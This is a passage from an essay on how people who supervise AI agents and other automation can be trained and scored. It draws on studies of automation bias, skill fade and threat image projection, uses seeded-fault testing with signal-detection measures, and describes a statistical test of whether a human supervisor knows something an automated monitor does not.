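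In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) tested the ShadowBox method on US Marines who were learning to deal with foreign civilians without antagonizing them. All the trainees worked through four scenarios in about three hours, but only some saw the experts' answers. Each trainee's score was the share of decision points at which their first choice matched the experts' first choice.

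| | Saw the experts' answers (29 Marines) | Did not (31 Marines) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the experts on the last scenario | 59% | 44% |
| Scored higher on the last scenario than on the first | 20 | 14 |
| Scored lower | 8 | 17 |

The two groups had scored about the same on the first scenario, so three hours of reading other people's reasons seems to have had an effect. However, Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers did not fit the approach the course was meant to teach. That was sensible because those five had little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. But it means a high score shows agreement with three people who had the desired outlook, not that a Marine would handle a real crowd better.

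The comparison has other weaknesses. Klein and Borders describe the assignment as random, yet everyone who saw the experts' answers was at one base, while the others came from two. They did not retest the Marines weeks later or follow them on the job. Klein and Borders also both worked for the company that developed the training. In a second evaluation, 30 army officers used a tablet version for an average of 47 minutes, and their match with the experts rose from 48% to 58%. That evaluation had no comparison group, and everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the match may have risen because the last scenario was easier.

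ShadowBox would be easy to adapt to AI agents. A team could take logs of past runs, stop each log at several points, and ask trainees whether to continue, inspect, pause or halt. The team knows how those runs ended, so it could compare the trainees' choices with the outcomes as well as with the experts' opinions.

There is better evidence that training in interpretation can change what people do at work. J-PAL (2025), a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a Chicago police course called Situational Decision-Making. Its designers thought that officers under pressure often act on their first reading of a situation, so the course taught them to consider other readings. *A Cognitive View of Policing*, by Dube, MacArthur and Shah, reports a randomised trial with 2,070 officers. Those who took the course used force less often, made fewer discretionary arrests and were less likely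 to be injured, although they were as active as before. The result may not carry over to supervisors, who mostly watch screens rather than meet people face to face, but it was measured in the field and not on a test that resembled the course.

### Training with failures

Supervisors who have only seen automation work may not believe it can fail. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that instructions could overcome automation bias, but letting people experience a failure during training seems to help more than warning them.

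In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the relevant information before they accepted its advice. They still did not always check enough, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a false recommendation.

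A related experiment suggests that people learn to distrust only the part of an automated system they saw fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of 24 participants experience alarms that failed to sound during training, and merely told the others that failures could happen. Those with this experience became better at noticing problems when no alarm sounded. But they did not become more careful about the aid's diagnoses, and they followed false ones about as often as the others.

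Both studies tested people on the simulator they had trained on, so neither shows that the extra caution carries over to other machines. The second result suggests that people training to supervise AI agents should encounter several kinds of failure. Someone who has learned that an agent's tests can miss a defect may still believe the agent's explanation of what the code does.

General courses on AI may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received correct advice throughout and scored 85% on average. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and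 scored 73%. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have prevented a bigger drop, but bad advice still lowered the trained doctors' scores.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners practise detecting threats while they work. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. If the screener lets the bag through, the software displays what they missed.

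Real threats are so rare that screeners come to expect none. The inserted images make threats a little more common and let screeners find out about their misses, which almost never happens with real bags. They also let employers score screeners during ordinary work instead of in an examination room.

The scores build up slowly, though. If one bag in 200 contains an inserted threat, a screener has to examine 4,000 bags to see 20 of them. Scores can also be too high for screeners who recognise pictures they have seen before or have learned what inserted images tend to look like. Hardly anyone brings a real bomb to an airport, so nobody can check directly whether screeners with good scores would find one.

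Researchers can test whether practice carries over to unfamiliar objects. In *Investigating training, transfer and viewpoint effects resulting from recurrent CBT of X-ray image interpretation*, Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues (2008) found that regular computer-based training made X-ray screeners better at detecting prohibited items, including new ones that looked similar to those in the training. Detecting similar items is an easier test of transfer than detecting a weapon of a completely different shape.

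### Keeping skills in use

People lose what they learn in training if they never use it. In 1983, Bainbridge advised letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible.

Practice has to include the skills that fade, which for airline pilots seem to be mental ones such as keeping track of their position. Switching off the autopilot while the computer continues to navigate would do little to maintain those skills. Similarly, a developer who types in a solution that an agent has worked out gets little practice at solving the problem. Finding the cause of a bug without help is closer to what developers need to do when supervising.

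Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough, and the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies suggest different answers. A team can judge its own needs from its scheduled unaided work. If people take longer each quarter to find bugs by themselves, or find fewer of them, the schedule includes too little unaided work.

Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous or too rare in real work, but trainees may learn only how to handle the exercise. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure. The pilots responded smoothly when an emergency was presented as it had been in training, but their responses were slower and varied much more when it came unexpectedly.

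Varying the exercises may help supervisors handle unexpected problems. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise handling a damaged aircraft. One group knew roughly what to expect, while the other faced more varied and less predictable problems. The second group did better in a surprise test with a new problem. The study was small, but its result supports Bainbridge's argument that operators should learn general strategies, because trainers cannot simulate faults they have not anticipated.

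Rotating people off a screen after a short time protects their attention. EU rules, for example, normally require airport screeners to take a break from X-ray images after 20 minutes of continuous viewing. Rotating people between supervising a job and doing it, perhaps for a week in every two months, is meant to protect their skill. This longer rotation reduces the organisation's output somewhat, and the case for it rests mainly on research into how skills fade.

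### When juniors no longer do the work

Rotation maintains skills people already have, but people who start a job after automation has taken over the simpler tasks may never learn those skills.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 software developers, most of them junior, as they learned a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant for the coding task, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the coding task only slightly faster, and that difference could be due to chance.

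Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. But they chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. The quiz came right after a short task, so it gives little evidence of skill after a year on the job. Still, debugging is close to what a supervisor of coding agents has to do.

*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) is a two-year study of how trainee surgeons in hospitals learned to operate with robots. In traditional surgery, the senior surgeon needed a second pair of hands, so trainees routinely took part. With a robot, the senior surgeon could do almost the whole operation alone. Most trainees therefore got little practice, even though the hospitals had not decided to train fewer surgeons.

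Organisations may be able to replace some of the lost practice with simulations. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition*, note that shorter training hours had left new doctors with fewer chances to manage critically ill patients. They interviewed experts and novices about the cues they used and built simulations of sepsis from the answers. A hospital can use these to show a trainee, in an afternoon, several cases that might otherwise take a year to come along.

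Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) argue in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning* that people keep learning when they question AI output and work out why it is right or wrong. They expect this to matter most for people with intermediate skill, who can sense that something is off but can't yet say why. Beginners may not notice the problem at all. The theory offers three propositions for others to test and is so far supported by 16 interviews with people who write research software. One interviewee said they didn't look into the code until the results failed a "sniff test", which is little use to someone who doesn't yet know what good results look like.

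A manager could therefore give juniors some tasks to do without AI, even when an agent would be quicker, and have them say what they think is wrong with an agent's work before a senior colleague explains it. Both exercises take time now, and the benefit may go to whichever company employs the juniors in five years, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

### Scoring a supervisor

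An organisation can test its supervisors with seeded faults, which are errors inserted on purpose. It also has to include cases without errors, so that it can count false alarms.

Suppose a supervisor reviews 120 pieces of an agent's work, 20 with a seeded fault and 100 without. They catch 16 of the faults and raise five false alarms. Their hit rate is 80% and their false-alarm rate is 5%. Signal detection theory combines these into d′, the measure of sensitivity that researchers used for the radiologists:

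d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 2.5 is well above the d′ of about 1 for radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second. But the tasks differ, and almost anyone would get a high d′ on an easy set of faults.

Supervisors with the same d′ can behave very differently, depending on how readily they suspect a fault.

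| Supervisor | Faults caught | False alarms in sound work | d′ | Likelihood ratio of a suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to suspect | 93% | 15% | 2.5 | 6 |
| In the example | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 16 |
| Slow to suspect | 56% | 1% | 2.5 | 56 |

All three supervisors are equally good at telling faulty work from sound work. If a missed fault could be a disaster and a check takes two minutes, the organisation should want the supervisor who is quick to suspect a fault. If each suspicion halts a factory, it may prefer one who is slower to suspect. New instructions may be enough to change how readily someone suspects a fault, but improving their ability to tell faulty work from sound work (d′) takes training or better information.

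Twenty faults are too few for a precise score. The 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of 16 in 20 is about 58% to 92%, and the interval for d′ is roughly 1.7 to 3.2. A colleague who caught 12 of the 20 might be just as good, and someone who caught all 20 could still have a true catch rate of about 84%. The organisation would need around 60 seeded faults to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points either way. Spreading these over several months, or pooling the results of a whole team, makes more sense than ranking individuals after a single session.

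### Why confidence and activity are poor substitutes

Asking supervisors how sure they are takes much less effort than testing them, but the programmers were nearly as confident when they missed silent defects as when they fixed them. Confidence is more informative in some other tasks. In *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis* (2008), clinicians looked at recordings of premature babies' vital signs and judged which babies had developed sepsis. They were typically right about 67% of the recordings, and about 82% of those on which they felt very confident. An organisation can't know which pattern applies to its own supervisors until it has compared their confidence with their results on a test with known answers.

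In that study's test, the clinicians caught 53% of the babies with sepsis and correctly cleared 80% of the others, a d′ of about 0.9. Neonatal nurses describe many cues in interviews, but these clinicians had only graphs and could not see the babies' skin or movements.

Activity logs record how long someone had a page open, how many actions they approved and how often they interrupted the agent. The logs can show that a supervisor approved 200 requests in four minutes, but not whether a slower supervisor understood what was on the screen. In one study, most of the radiologists who missed a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan had looked straight at it. If managers reward activity, supervisors can also raise these numbers by leaving pages open or interrupting the agent for no reason.

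### How seeded faults can mislead

As in the silent-defect experiment, the result of a seeded-fault test depends heavily on the choice of faults. People who write these faults tend to think of human errors, but an agent may make different ones. Faults that the agent produced and someone later found are a better starting point, although they leave out those nobody has found.

People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, which may partly explain why the radiologists in the screening study missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. Seeding faults into ordinary work is more realistic, but supervisors then see more faults than usual, which may keep them more alert. They could catch a smaller share of faults once the seeding stops.

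The share of faults in the test also affects how often a suspicion is correct. In the example, 16 of the supervisor's 21 suspicions were correct, or 76%. If only one piece of work in 100 were faulty on the job, a supervisor with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would be right about just 14% of suspicions. A manager who had seen only the test results might wrongly conclude that the supervisor had become careless.

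Some of the false alarms may be real faults, because the 100 sound cases are only believed to be sound. If two of the five that the supervisor flagged turn out to contain faults that everyone else had missed, the supervisor caught 18 of 22 faults and raised three false alarms in 98 sound cases. The d′ then rises to about 2.8. Someone should therefore investigate every false alarm before counting it against the supervisor.

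Supervisors may miss a seeded fault, so the system must remove it automatically before it reaches customers, and someone must confirm that it did. Supervisors who expect tests may also mistake a real emergency for a test. They should respond to every fault as if it were real, and learn whether it was a test only after they have acted.

### Does the supervisor know something the algorithm doesn't?

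Many organisations will have both a human supervisor and an automated monitor. A supervisor who is less accurate than the monitor may still be worth having if they notice things that it can't measure. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this:

1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in all the information the algorithm uses.
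2. Measure how well the expert's judgements fit what actually happened in each case.
3. Pick some of the pairs at random, swap the expert's two judgements within each of them, and measure the fit again. Repeat this many times.
4. If the real judgements fit better than almost all the swapped versions, the expert was using information that the algorithm lacked.

An expert who knows only what the algorithm knows has no basis for distinguishing the two cases in a pair. Any difference between the expert's judgements of the two is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one, so swapping the judgements should not reduce accuracy on average.

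Suppose a team finds 40 pairs of agent runs that its monitor can't distinguish. In ten of the pairs, one run was faulty and the other sound, and the supervisor suspected only one of the two. Only these ten pairs affect the result, because swapping the supervisor's two judgements within any of the other 30 wouldn't change how many are correct. If the supervisor suspected the faulty run in nine of the ten, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, so the supervisor very probably had information that the monitor lacked.

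Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score did not use, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Replacing the doctors with the score would have lost that information, but letting them overrule it freely could have made decisions worse. A hospital could try to find out what its doctors notice that the score leaves out, perhaps with the critical decision method, and add it to the score.

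The test can't show what the extra information is or when to follow the expert. A supervisor could also fail it because there were too few closely matched pairs. If a supervisor's suspicion leads someone to repair a run before it goes wrong, the run will look sound and the correct suspicion will count as a mistake. To avoid this, the team has to record the supervisor's judgement before anyone acts on it, and have someone who has not seen that judgement decide whether the original run was faulty.
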